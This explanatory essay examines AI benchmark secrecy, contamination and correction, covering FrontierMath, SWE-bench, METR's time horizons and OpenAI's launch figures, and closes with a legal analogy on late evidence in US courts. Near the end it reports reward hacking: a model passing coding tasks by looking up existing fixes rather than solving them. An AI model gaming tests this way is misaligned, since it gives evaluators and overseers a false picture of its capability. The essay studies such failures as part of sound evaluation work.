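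OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. But the leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro in a similar way.

### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, was supposed to avoid this by keeping nearly all the problems private. The mathematicians who wrote them signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email about the problems or work on them in common online editors. The Decoder reports that most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

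On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored over 25%. The next-best model had scored about 2%. The same day, Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support publicly, in an updated version of its paper.

In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Its author had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that this was largely true. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and had not seen a separate held-out set.

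Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing this held-out set and had not yet verified the 25% score, although he personally believed the score. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. OpenAI would get only the statements of those 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. So when OpenAI announced its score, nobody could check it on problems that the company had never had access to.

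Several commenters thought the promise not to train on the problems missed the point, because a company that can run a test whenever it likes can use it to guide development without training on it. OpenAI denied doing this with o3, but outsiders could not confirm the denial, and rival developers did not have the same access.

Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, and it scored lower than OpenAI had reported. A TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's figure probably came from a version with more computing power than the public one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, and had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290. The lower score is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

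The held-out problems now allow a more direct check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of them but not to the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 and 42% of the 53:

Gap = 52 − 42 = 10 points

Standard error = √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 points

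95% confidence interval ≈ 10 ± 1.96 × 7.5, or about −5 to 25 points

The data are compatible with both no inflation and a lot of it. Epoch AI would need about 770 problems in each set to narrow the interval to 5 points either side.

The gap also depends on whether the held-out problems are equally hard. Testing a rival's model that has seen neither set could help estimate the difference in difficulty. If it scored 45% on the 237 problems and 38% on the 53 held-out ones, about 7 points of the 10-point gap would probably be due to difficulty.

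On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, the gap is reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI can see and 55% of the 20 that it can't. Luck alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. The held-out problems may be easier. These results give no sign that OpenAI's access raised its scores, but the sets are too small to rule it out.

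### Degrees of disclosure

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish topics but not items | The questions and answers | Outsiders can't check the items |
| Publish sample items | The remaining items | Developers can practise the format |
| Hold out some items | An independent check on the public score | Each set is smaller, so its score is less precise |
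| Have a third party keep the items | The items, even from a developer that funds the test | Money, delay and reliance on the third party |
| Renew the items regularly | Each new round, from earlier leaks | Constant writing, and linking runs to compare rounds |
| Reveal the items after use | Outsiders' ability to check the result | The items can't serve as a secret test again |

The public sample can be a small or large part of a test. FrontierMath publishes 12 of its 338 problems, and GIM publishes three-quarters of its items. A larger sample helps outsiders judge the test's quality but also gives developers more to train on.

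Third-party custody works best if the developer's servers never receive the test questions. For this reason, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model, on another company's servers. Those servers returned so many errors that Epoch tested the model on 100 randomly chosen problems from the three easier tiers instead of all 290, which made the score less precise. A company that keeps its model's weights private would have to let the custodian run the model in a secure setting, or promise not to keep the questions. A written promise is better than a verbal one because a developer that breaks it takes a bigger legal risk, but it is still hard to check whether the developer has kept it.

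Zhang and colleagues believed companies would probably not train on questions sent to their servers, but held back a few extra problems in case they did. They also committed to publishing GSM1k in June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. An owner who sets the release condition in advance can't keep a test secret indefinitely to avoid criticism. If the evaluator also publishes a hash of the test before the run, outsiders can check that the released items are the ones the evaluator used.

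Some public tests are safe for a while because they have no known answers to leak. Epoch AI has published a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August 2026. As people solve them, Epoch AI can drop those solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This works only in fields where someone can check an answer without already knowing it.

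For most rankings, the best arrangement is probably to publish the topics, scoring rules and a few samples before tuning begins, have an outside party hold the final items, and release them after the round. Developers then know what to aim for without knowing the questions. The main drawback is that somebody has to write a new set each time. Tests for dangerous abilities may never be safe to publish, because some of the items could help people do harm, so vetted outside reviewers would have to check those tests instead.

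### Errors and insiders

The main objection to secret tests is that mistakes survive in them because few people can check them. FrontierMath is an example. In June 2026, some 19 months after announcing the benchmark, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Publishing a test lets more people check it, but someone still has to pay for the work, and the mistakes may not be found quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI reported its faults, and finding them took several teams of engineers.

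Secrecy can also favour insiders, as the FrontierMath dispute showed. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised OpenAI for secretly paying for a benchmark and getting privileged access to it. *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson, 2025) suggested that mathematicians build open tests without non-disclosure agreements. That would give every developer the same access, but they could all train on the questions.

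Equal access is a more practical remedy. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI offers, for a fee, the programs that check solutions to a separate collection of unsolved problems, and commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively. The fee still favours richer companies, but no developer can buy access that its rivals are refused. Evaluators should also publish who funds a test, who owns it and who can see which parts, which they can do without revealing any questions.

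Outsiders can find suspicious test items without reading them if the evaluator publishes which numbered items each model got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses the correlation between models' results on one item and their scores on all the others. Models that do well elsewhere tend to succeed on a good item. One item in the paper's analysis had a correlation of 0.84, but two others had correlations close to zero or negative, meaning some otherwise strong models did worse on them. Such an item may have a wrong answer in the key, or it may test an unusual skill.

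Results for individual items would also help a developer that submits repeated versions, because the developer could see which items each change helped with. An evaluator can prevent this by releasing item results only after the round ends.

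## How can a faulty test be corrected without spoiling old results?

Test owners often discover mistakes in a test after dozens of models have taken it. Leaving a mistake uncorrected keeps the scores comparable but wrong. Correcting it makes new scores more accurate, but they can't be compared with the old ones until the owner works out how the earlier models would have done on the corrected test. How much work that takes depends on which part of the test was faulty.

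### Which old scores can be recalculated

An evaluator who has kept every model's answers can repair many faults without running a model again.

| Change | Can stored outputs give the new score? | When must the models run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing an answer key | Yes, by marking the old answers again | If the question's wording changes too |
| Removing an item | Yes, from the marks on each item | Never |
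| Changing the grader | Yes, by giving it the old answers | If it needs something nobody stored |
| Changing the harness | No | Always |
| Changing the scoring formula | Yes, from the marks on each item | Never |

On 23 January 2026, Epoch AI fixed faults in two problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the stored solutions and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. The old answers were to a different question, so Epoch AI had to run the models again on the corrected problem, and two of them solved it.

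Epoch AI re-ran only models that had scored over 10%. A model that had solved five of the 48 private problems (10.4%) could therefore gain a sixth, while one that had solved four (8.3%) was not re-run. This is a sensible way to save effort at the top of a leaderboard, but it slightly favours strong models.

Harness changes cause more trouble. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) tenfold because models kept exceeding it. There is no way to tell from a stored answer how a model would have done with more tokens, so Epoch AI re-ran a selection of recent, high-performing models. The other models kept their scores from the lower limit. If some of them would also have scored higher with more tokens, comparing them with the newer models exaggerates progress.

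When evaluators move a test to a new harness, they can at least check that the new setup reproduces a known result. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, matching OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 before relying on its own setup.

Stored outputs also let people mark old answers in ways the test's owner never planned. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), researchers asked the software's maintainers to review code that five models had already written in Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified runs, so nobody had to run the models again.

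### Version numbers, change logs and archives

Whoever corrects a test should give the corrected test a new version number, so that people can tell which version a score came from. FrontierMath went from version 1.1.0 to 1.1.4 in ten weeks. Two of the steps were routine software upgrades, and one allowed a run to count even if 2% of its items failed to complete. The step to 1.1.4 dealt with the two faulty Tier 4 problems, which together were worth about four points, so a small change in the version number can come with a noticeable change in scores.

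Readers also need a change log, a dated list of what changed and why. In the 6 March 2026 entry of its log for SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI describes a change to how it gives tools to some OpenAI models and notes that it doesn't expect existing scores to change. That note is useful but only a prediction, which a linking run on both versions would test.

Finally, the owner should keep the old version of the test and its scores available. Otherwise nobody can check an earlier claim against the test it was based on.

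### When every score rises, but not equally

In this invented example, three models take a 100-item test. Ten items are broken because the grader accepts the right answer only in an unusual form. The test's owner removes those ten items.

| Model | Old score | Broken items passed | New score, out of 90 items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 0 | 80.0% | +8.0 |
| B | 74% | 6 | 75.6% | +1.6 |
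| C | 45% | 0 | 50.0% | +5.0 |

Each new score is:

(items passed − broken items passed) ÷ (100 − 10)

Every score rises, because every model did worse on the broken items than on the test as a whole. Dividing by 90 instead of 100 raises A's and C's scores by the same proportion, so A gains more points because it started with the higher score. B had passed six of the broken items, perhaps because its training data contained the peculiar answers, so it gains the least and loses first place to A.

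If the owner had retested only A and C, both new scores would have equalled the old score divided by 0.9. The owner might then have applied the same conversion to B and got 82.2%, which is 6.6 points too high. A linking run should therefore include models from several developers as well as strong and weak ones. If the owner has B's marks on each item, no conversion is needed.

### FrontierMath's second version

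Epoch AI revised FrontierMath much more thoroughly in June 2026. It had warned users in a notice dated 11 May on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores once people had checked them.

Version 2 appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI changed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12. Version 1 is still online with its own log.

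Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The published prompt, token limits and list of mathematical software are the same for both versions of the test, so the rise probably comes from the corrected problems rather than the harness.

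A small mistake in a test problem can penalise a capable model. Epoch AI misstated one public sample problem, and several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as stated. If all 147 errors had made the grader reject sound mathematics in this way, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on version 1. The real maximum was presumably higher, because some errors would have affected only some solutions.

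Because the rankings are similar, comparisons between models based on version 1 still largely hold. But version 1 scores understated how much mathematics every model could do, so judgments of AI's mathematical ability based on them were too low. Joining the two sets of scores in one chart would also be misleading, because the change of version would look like a jump in ability in June.

Announcing the problem early was also a good decision. For a month people knew the scores were unreliable and had nothing better, which was awkward, but without the announcement they would have kept trusting those scores.

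### METR's new tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect.

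Changing both at once makes it hard to tell which change affected a score, so METR ran three models in all four combinations. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching from Vivaria to the newer Inspect software lowered o3's estimated time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by three on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect. Chance explains some of this, since the uncertainty range for o3 on the old tasks runs from roughly 40 to 170 minutes. METR concluded that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the changes.

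The new tasks moved models' horizons in different directions. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew from about 16 to about 59, although neither model had changed.

This made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 21% shorter means about 26% more doublings in a year. The two estimates also use slightly different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 that had a horizon on the old version.

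Some of the others were no longer available. METR had run two older OpenAI models on the new tasks, still under Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew them. A benchmark owner who expects to revise a test should do the linking runs early, because a closed model can't be run once its developer has withdrawn it.

METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones, and the resulting trend had the same doubling time since 2019 as before, 196 days. Both trends share their earliest points, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

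METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. It still considers the new set better, and it probably is, because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others are estimates. If METR had written down its criteria before the update, outsiders could have checked that it hadn't picked tasks for their effect on the trend.

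### A mistake in METR's formula

Five weeks later METR corrected a mistake in the calculation itself. It estimates a model's chance of completing a task with this curve:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the model's results.

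Until 3 March 2026, the program also penalised large values of β. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are meant to stop a formula from fitting noise, but this one made every curve a little too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Strong models are easier to misjudge because the set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results show how long a task must be before they fail.

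METR made the penalty so weak that it no longer mattered, then refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. No model had to repeat a task, because METR already had the results.

The correction was small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend to half or double the estimate. But unlike random error, which scatters scores in both directions, the mistake raised strong models' scores relative to those of weak models, and so exaggerated the trend. METR calculated the doubling times in its January announcement before making the correction.

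METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks these estimates, offers both the old and new versions with the code and data. Its one-line log entry for the fix omits the size and direction of the change. METR's post of 20 March includes both, along with the old and new formulas. A link to those details in the log would have saved readers the search.

Recalculating takes almost no effort, so a test's owner could try a dozen formulas and present the one with the most favorable result as a correction. In the same post, METR tried other reasonable ways of drawing the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR published the alternatives, most of which gave recent models shorter horizons than its official figures.

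### OpenAI's retraction of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI couldn't correct SWE-bench Pro because the test belongs to Scale AI. It could only withdraw its recommendation, which it did on 8 July 2026, about five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

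Some tests required details that the instructions did not mention, and some instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tests checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers found this fault most often, in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

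The audit doesn't provide a way to adjust old scores. The best reported pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Using the lower count, the model's score on the sound tasks could be anything from 73% (if it passed all 200 broken tasks) to 100% (if it passed only 56). Finding the exact score would require the model's result on each task.

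On 22 September, Scale released a second version with 642 validated public tasks, according to the software company Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro*. That is 89 fewer than before, although OpenAI had counted at least 200 broken ones. Scale may have repaired the rest or disagreed with OpenAI about them. A month later, Scale's public leaderboard still showed the same scores as in July.

Correcting a test can affect safety decisions as well as rankings. OpenAI says it uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A test that rejects good answers makes a model look less capable than it is, and so perhaps safer. After correcting such a test, a developer should check the new scores of its released models against the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

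### Launch figures that changed within hours

OpenAI was much less open about the figures in its launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the post to trace unexplained changes in the scores.

| Figure | First copy, 2:23 pm | Later that afternoon | By the evening of 4 September |
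|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 pm, took it down and then put it back. The copy with the 2% rate dates from 5:20 pm, about when most people could first open the page.

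OpenAI pointed to ordinary variation between runs. It also told Fortune that it had made the changes so the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It said it had taken the post down for an unrelated reason that it could not disclose.

Its explanation is plausible for FrontierMath. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and Fable 5.1's three scores match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Repeated runs could easily differ by that much. The explanation fits the ExploitBench change less well, because OpenAI later said that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI was considering going back to 5.5%.

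Some of the changes favoured rivals. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Claude Fable 5.1 went from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. The ExploitBench change also made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller. But the drop in Fable 5.1's mathematics score widened Astra's lead on that test from about 10 points to about 20, before the lead settled at about 15. TNW judged that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. They don't prove that OpenAI chose the figures to make its model look better, but a company that can replace figures without giving a reason can't rule out that suspicion.

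Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that companies can rerun an evaluation under different conditions to get a better score, which people in the industry call "benchmaxxing". They also complained that OpenAI had not published the number of items in its hallucination test. Luck could easily account for the difference between 4.2% and 2% if there were 200 items, but almost certainly not if there were 2,000.

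Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who wants companies to explain revised scores, wasn't surprised that these scores changed so close to a launch. A single line would have been enough to explain the change to Fable 5.1's mathematics score, if it gave the old and new figures, the time, the settings of each run and the reason for preferring the second. OpenAI already does something like this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which opens with a change log. Entries for 9 September explain revisions to the alignment section, including a clarification of which evaluations OpenAI built after training.

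### Does an audit of surprising failures miss half the errors?

People usually look for faults in a test after a good model fails it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. They therefore find tests that reject correct answers but rarely find tests that accept wrong ones, because nobody is surprised when a strong model passes.

Correcting only one kind of fault can make a score less accurate than correcting neither. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which ten reject every answer and ten accept every answer. A model that can truly solve half of any group of tasks passes 40 of the 80 sound ones, none of the first ten and all of the other ten:

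- **No correction:** 50 of 100, or 50%
- **Removing only the tasks that reject every answer:** 50 of 90, or 55.6%
- **Removing both kinds:** 40 of 80, or 50%

The errors happened to cancel out until the audit removed half of them. Real errors won't cancel out so exactly, but an audit that checks only failures will tend to raise scores.

There is good evidence that models pass coding tasks for the wrong reasons. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to review runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes at its maximum setting, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply once Jain's team at Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access. Cursor sells its own coding tools, so it has an interest in how people judge such models, but Artificial Analysis had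 already dropped the test from its coding index because of the copying.

An evaluator can't repair this fault from stored answers. Marking the copied repairs as failures would be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without help. The evaluator has to block access to the solutions and run the model again. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI already blocks network access and deletes the later project history.

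Models also pass tests with code that is their own but not good enough. For its study of SWE-bench Verified, METR paid maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review repairs for 95 of the 500 tasks, and included the original human repairs for comparison. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the repairs that had passed the automatic tests.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro improved on its earlier one by looking for tests that were too easy to pass. But the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks the filter had flagged, so they could reject mistaken flags but couldn't find faults the filter had missed in the other 445 tasks.

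Economists have the same problem when a language model labels their data. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) discusses a team that, from a random sample of 1,000 job advertisements, read only the 26 that a classifier had labelled as remote work and found nine of those labels wrong. This check couldn't reveal remote jobs that the classifier had missed. In a second dataset, from LinkedIn, correcting the missed cases removed all of the bias, while correcting the false labels removed none.

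Some auditors also check items they haven't flagged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method that jointly estimates item difficulty and model ability, and flags items whose results don't fit. The answer key was wrong or merely subjective for 81% of the flagged items, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But unflagged items usually far outnumber flagged ones. If the method flagged 100 items out of 1,000, about 81 of those would be faulty, and so would about 27 of the other 900, so correcting only the flagged items would leave a quarter of the faults in place.

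The same analysis found that faulty answers had benefited one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers during training. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while comparable models agreed with 38%, so it may have learned the benchmark's mistakes. An audit that started from this model's failures would have missed most of the mislabeled items, because the model had matched the wrong labels and been marked correct.

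One person did check all of SWE-bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the auditor estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable and says they reported this to the test's owners but got no reply. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tests that are too easy to pass, so the two don't contradict each other.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged items takes much less work than checking every item. If engineers reviewed 100 of the 445 unflagged SWE-bench Pro tasks and found no faults, OpenAI could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 445, or at most 13 tasks, were broken. The sample should include tasks that models passed, with the models' names hidden so the reviewers can't tell whose score a correction would change.

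## How do courts decide whether late evidence may come in?

Before a trial, each side names the witnesses and exhibits it plans to use, but important evidence sometimes turns up afterwards. The judge then has to weigh fairness to the other side against the risk of deciding the case without that evidence. Evaluators face a similar choice when somebody proposes a new test after they have fixed their list of tests. The court rules were written for lawsuits, so they are only an analogy for AI evaluation.

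### Why parties have to list their evidence

In a US federal civil case, the parties usually draw up a pretrial order. According to an introduction to *Payne v. S. S. Nabob* (1962), a ruling by the Third Circuit federal appeals court, the order sets out the claims, defences and issues, the witnesses each side expects to call, the exhibits and the likely length of the trial.

The list lets each side prepare. A party that meets an unexpected witness can't question that person beforehand, look for documents that contradict the testimony or find a witness of its own. *Shelak v. White Motor Company*, decided in 1978, arose from a fall caused by a broken step on a truck. The plaintiff's side did not find a doctor who would link the accident to a later heart attack until the day of jury selection. The appeals court called this "trial by ambush" and rejected the excuse that nobody suitable had turned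 up in almost two years.

The plaintiff had also called an undisclosed expert to testify about the step. In the same *Shelak* opinion, the judges did not overturn the result over this, because failing to name the expert was not enough on its own and the surprise did not seem to have harmed the defendant.

### From good cause to manifest injustice

The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* have separate provisions for making the lists, updating them and dealing with evidence that isn't on them.

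| Rule | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 26(a)(1) | Early in the case, each party names the people and documents it may use |
| 26(a)(3) | At least 30 days before trial, unless the judge sets another date, each party lists its witnesses and exhibits |
| 26(e) | A party that learns its disclosure was materially incomplete or wrong must correct it in good time |
| 16(b)(4) | A party needs good cause and the judge's consent to change the schedule |
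| 16(e) | After the final pretrial conference, the judge may change the resulting order only to prevent manifest injustice |
| 37(c)(1) | A party may not use evidence it failed to disclose, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless |

Changing the plan gets harder as the trial approaches. A party that wants more time early on needs good cause, but after the final conference it must show that keeping to the order would be plainly unjust.

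The duty to update in Rule 26(e) can require a party to tell its opponent about new evidence that it may not be able to use. In *Santiago v. Rabideau* (2021), for example, a plaintiff sought to add trial witnesses three years late, and the court had to consider Rule 37 as well as the duty to update.

Under Rule 37(c)(1), courts exclude late evidence by default. *Sanctions for Discovery Abuse* quotes the committee that drafted the rule, which wanted to give parties "a strong inducement" to disclose. But a judge can also make the late party pay the costs it caused, tell the jury about the failure to disclose, or choose another suitable penalty.

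These rules can conflict, as they did in a pay dispute between truck drivers and their employer. After the employer exposed flaws in a report by the drivers' expert, the drivers submitted a better one past the deadline. According to *Petrone v. Werner Enterprises Order* (2023), the original judge found that nothing had stopped the expert from noticing the flaws himself, and wrote that the drivers couldn't use their opponent's work "to hone the methodology". He found the delay neither justified nor harmless, but let the new report in anyway. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that this was a mistake because the drivers had shown no good cause for missing the deadline.

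### Two witnesses in a housing case

Many American judges use a set of factors from the Third Circuit's *Meyers v. Pennypack Woods Home Ownership Association* (1977) to decide whether to exclude late evidence. Michael Meyers, who was Black, had sued a Philadelphia housing association that had never had a Black member for racial discrimination.

Meyers listed seven witnesses on time. On 26 February 1976, three days after the pretrial conference, his lawyer sent the association and the judge more names, including Donald Sweeney, the association's former president, and Morris Milgram, who built racially integrated housing. Both would have testified that Black people had asked about the association's homes or applied without success.

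The association objected that it had not had a chance to question the two men. When the trial began on 17 March, the judge excluded both witnesses. He then ruled against Meyers, partly because he found that few Black people had ever enquired or applied, which both men would have disputed.

The appeals court held that the judge should have heard them. It set out four basic considerations:

- how far the evidence would surprise or otherwise harm the other side
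- whether that side could cure the harm
- how much the evidence would disrupt this trial or others
- whether the late party had acted in bad faith or broken the order wilfully

It also considered how important the evidence was, which later courts have treated as a fifth factor. The federal court for the District of Delaware lists it with the other four when deciding whether a failure to disclose was harmless.

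In Meyers's case, all five factors favoured letting the witnesses testify. The association already knew Sweeney. It had almost three weeks to question both men or ask what they would say, but did neither. Nobody had accused Meyers of bad faith. The appeals court called excluding critical evidence an "extreme" sanction and suggested postponing the trial for a few days at Meyers's expense. Since there was no jury, the judge could simply reopen the case and hear the two men.

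One of the three appeal judges, Joseph Weis, disagreed. The official period for questioning witnesses had ended, so the association would have needed the court's permission to question these ones. Meyers hadn't explained when he first learned of the witnesses or why he wasn't ready in time. Weis complained that the majority had made the association responsible for fixing a problem that Meyers had caused.

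His objection has some force, because a lenient court gives parties less reason to meet deadlines. But Meyers at least tried to change his list as soon as the conference ended. The Third Circuit noted that the claimant in the earlier *Payne* case had not tried in five and a half months to add witnesses or change his contentions.

The factors vary slightly from place to place. Sidley's *Dickerson v. U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a law firm's account of a Texas ruling, lists four: the importance of the evidence, the harm to the other side, whether a postponement would remedy that harm, and the reason for the delay.

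Courts protect the accuracy of the result by considering how important the late evidence is. In *Quinn v. Consolidated Freightways Corporation of Delaware*, a sexual harassment case, a penalty over disclosure in effect excluded testimony from a co-worker who might have supported the plaintiff's account. The jury found for the employer in less than an hour. The appeals court reversed the judgment because the trial judge's rulings had kept critical evidence from the jury.

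But considering the importance of late evidence can reward a party for being late with its best evidence, since the more it leaves out, the stronger its case for leniency. In one patent case, the defendants were late with their entire argument that three patents and parts of a fourth were invalid. The District of Delaware let the argument in, finding that its importance helped to outweigh any harm to the patent owner.

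### Three unexplained months in a patent case

Courts can be much stricter in patent cases. The federal trial court for Northern California requires a patent owner to file infringement contentions soon after the first case conference. In them, the owner identifies the product that allegedly infringes the patent and shows where each element of the patented invention appears in it. The accused company files its own contentions if it argues that the patent is invalid.

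The leading ruling on changing these documents is the Federal Circuit's *O2 Micro International Limited v. Monolithic Power Systems, Inc.* (2006). O2 Micro claimed that its rival had copied a patented circuit for powering the lamps in laptop screens. It first argued that one pin on the rival's chip performed a crucial step. It later wanted to rely on another, the "open lamp" pin, which detects a broken or missing lamp.

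| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2002 | O2 Micro has a data sheet that identifies the open lamp pin |
| April 2002 | It files contentions based only on the first pin |
| January 2003 | It files final contentions with the same theory |
| 24–25 February 2003 | The rival's chief engineer explains how the open lamp pin works |
| 23 May 2003 | O2 Micro sends its rival the new theory |
| 6 June 2003 | It asks the court for permission to use it |

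The local rules allowed such a change only for good cause. O2 Micro argued that new evidence was enough, but the appeals court held that a party must also act diligently once it has the evidence. Otherwise the lists would be "virtually meaningless" as a way to shape the rest of the case.

The party asking for the change has to prove that it acted diligently. O2 Micro's lawyers said they had been busy with other parts of the case and negotiating with the rival over changes to both sides' contentions. But they hadn't shown what work on the new theory took three months, and the negotiations had never produced an agreement. The appeals court therefore upheld the refusal to allow the change, without considering whether the delay had harmed the rival.

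This made the rule harsh for O2 Micro, whose expert had written a report only about the open lamp theory. The company therefore had no usable evidence for its original theory and lost without a trial. The Federal Circuit cited the importance of the missing material as a reason to uphold its exclusion, whereas in the Delaware case a similar gap had favoured the party responsible for it.

The courts differ partly because the lists serve different purposes. Patent contentions guide months of work, and much of that work can become useless if a party changes its theory. Adding two witnesses to a short trial without a jury does less damage. Even so, the appeals court warned that forcing parties to fix their final theories before gathering evidence could conflict with the federal rules. It approved of early lists because parties could change them if they acted quickly.

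The current rule, 3-6 in the Northern District of California's *Patent Local Rules* (2026), gives three examples of what may justify a change if it wouldn't unduly harm the other side:

- an unexpected ruling on what the patent's words mean
- recently found evidence that the invention wasn't new, despite an earlier diligent search
- recently found non-public information about the accused product, despite diligent efforts to get it earlier

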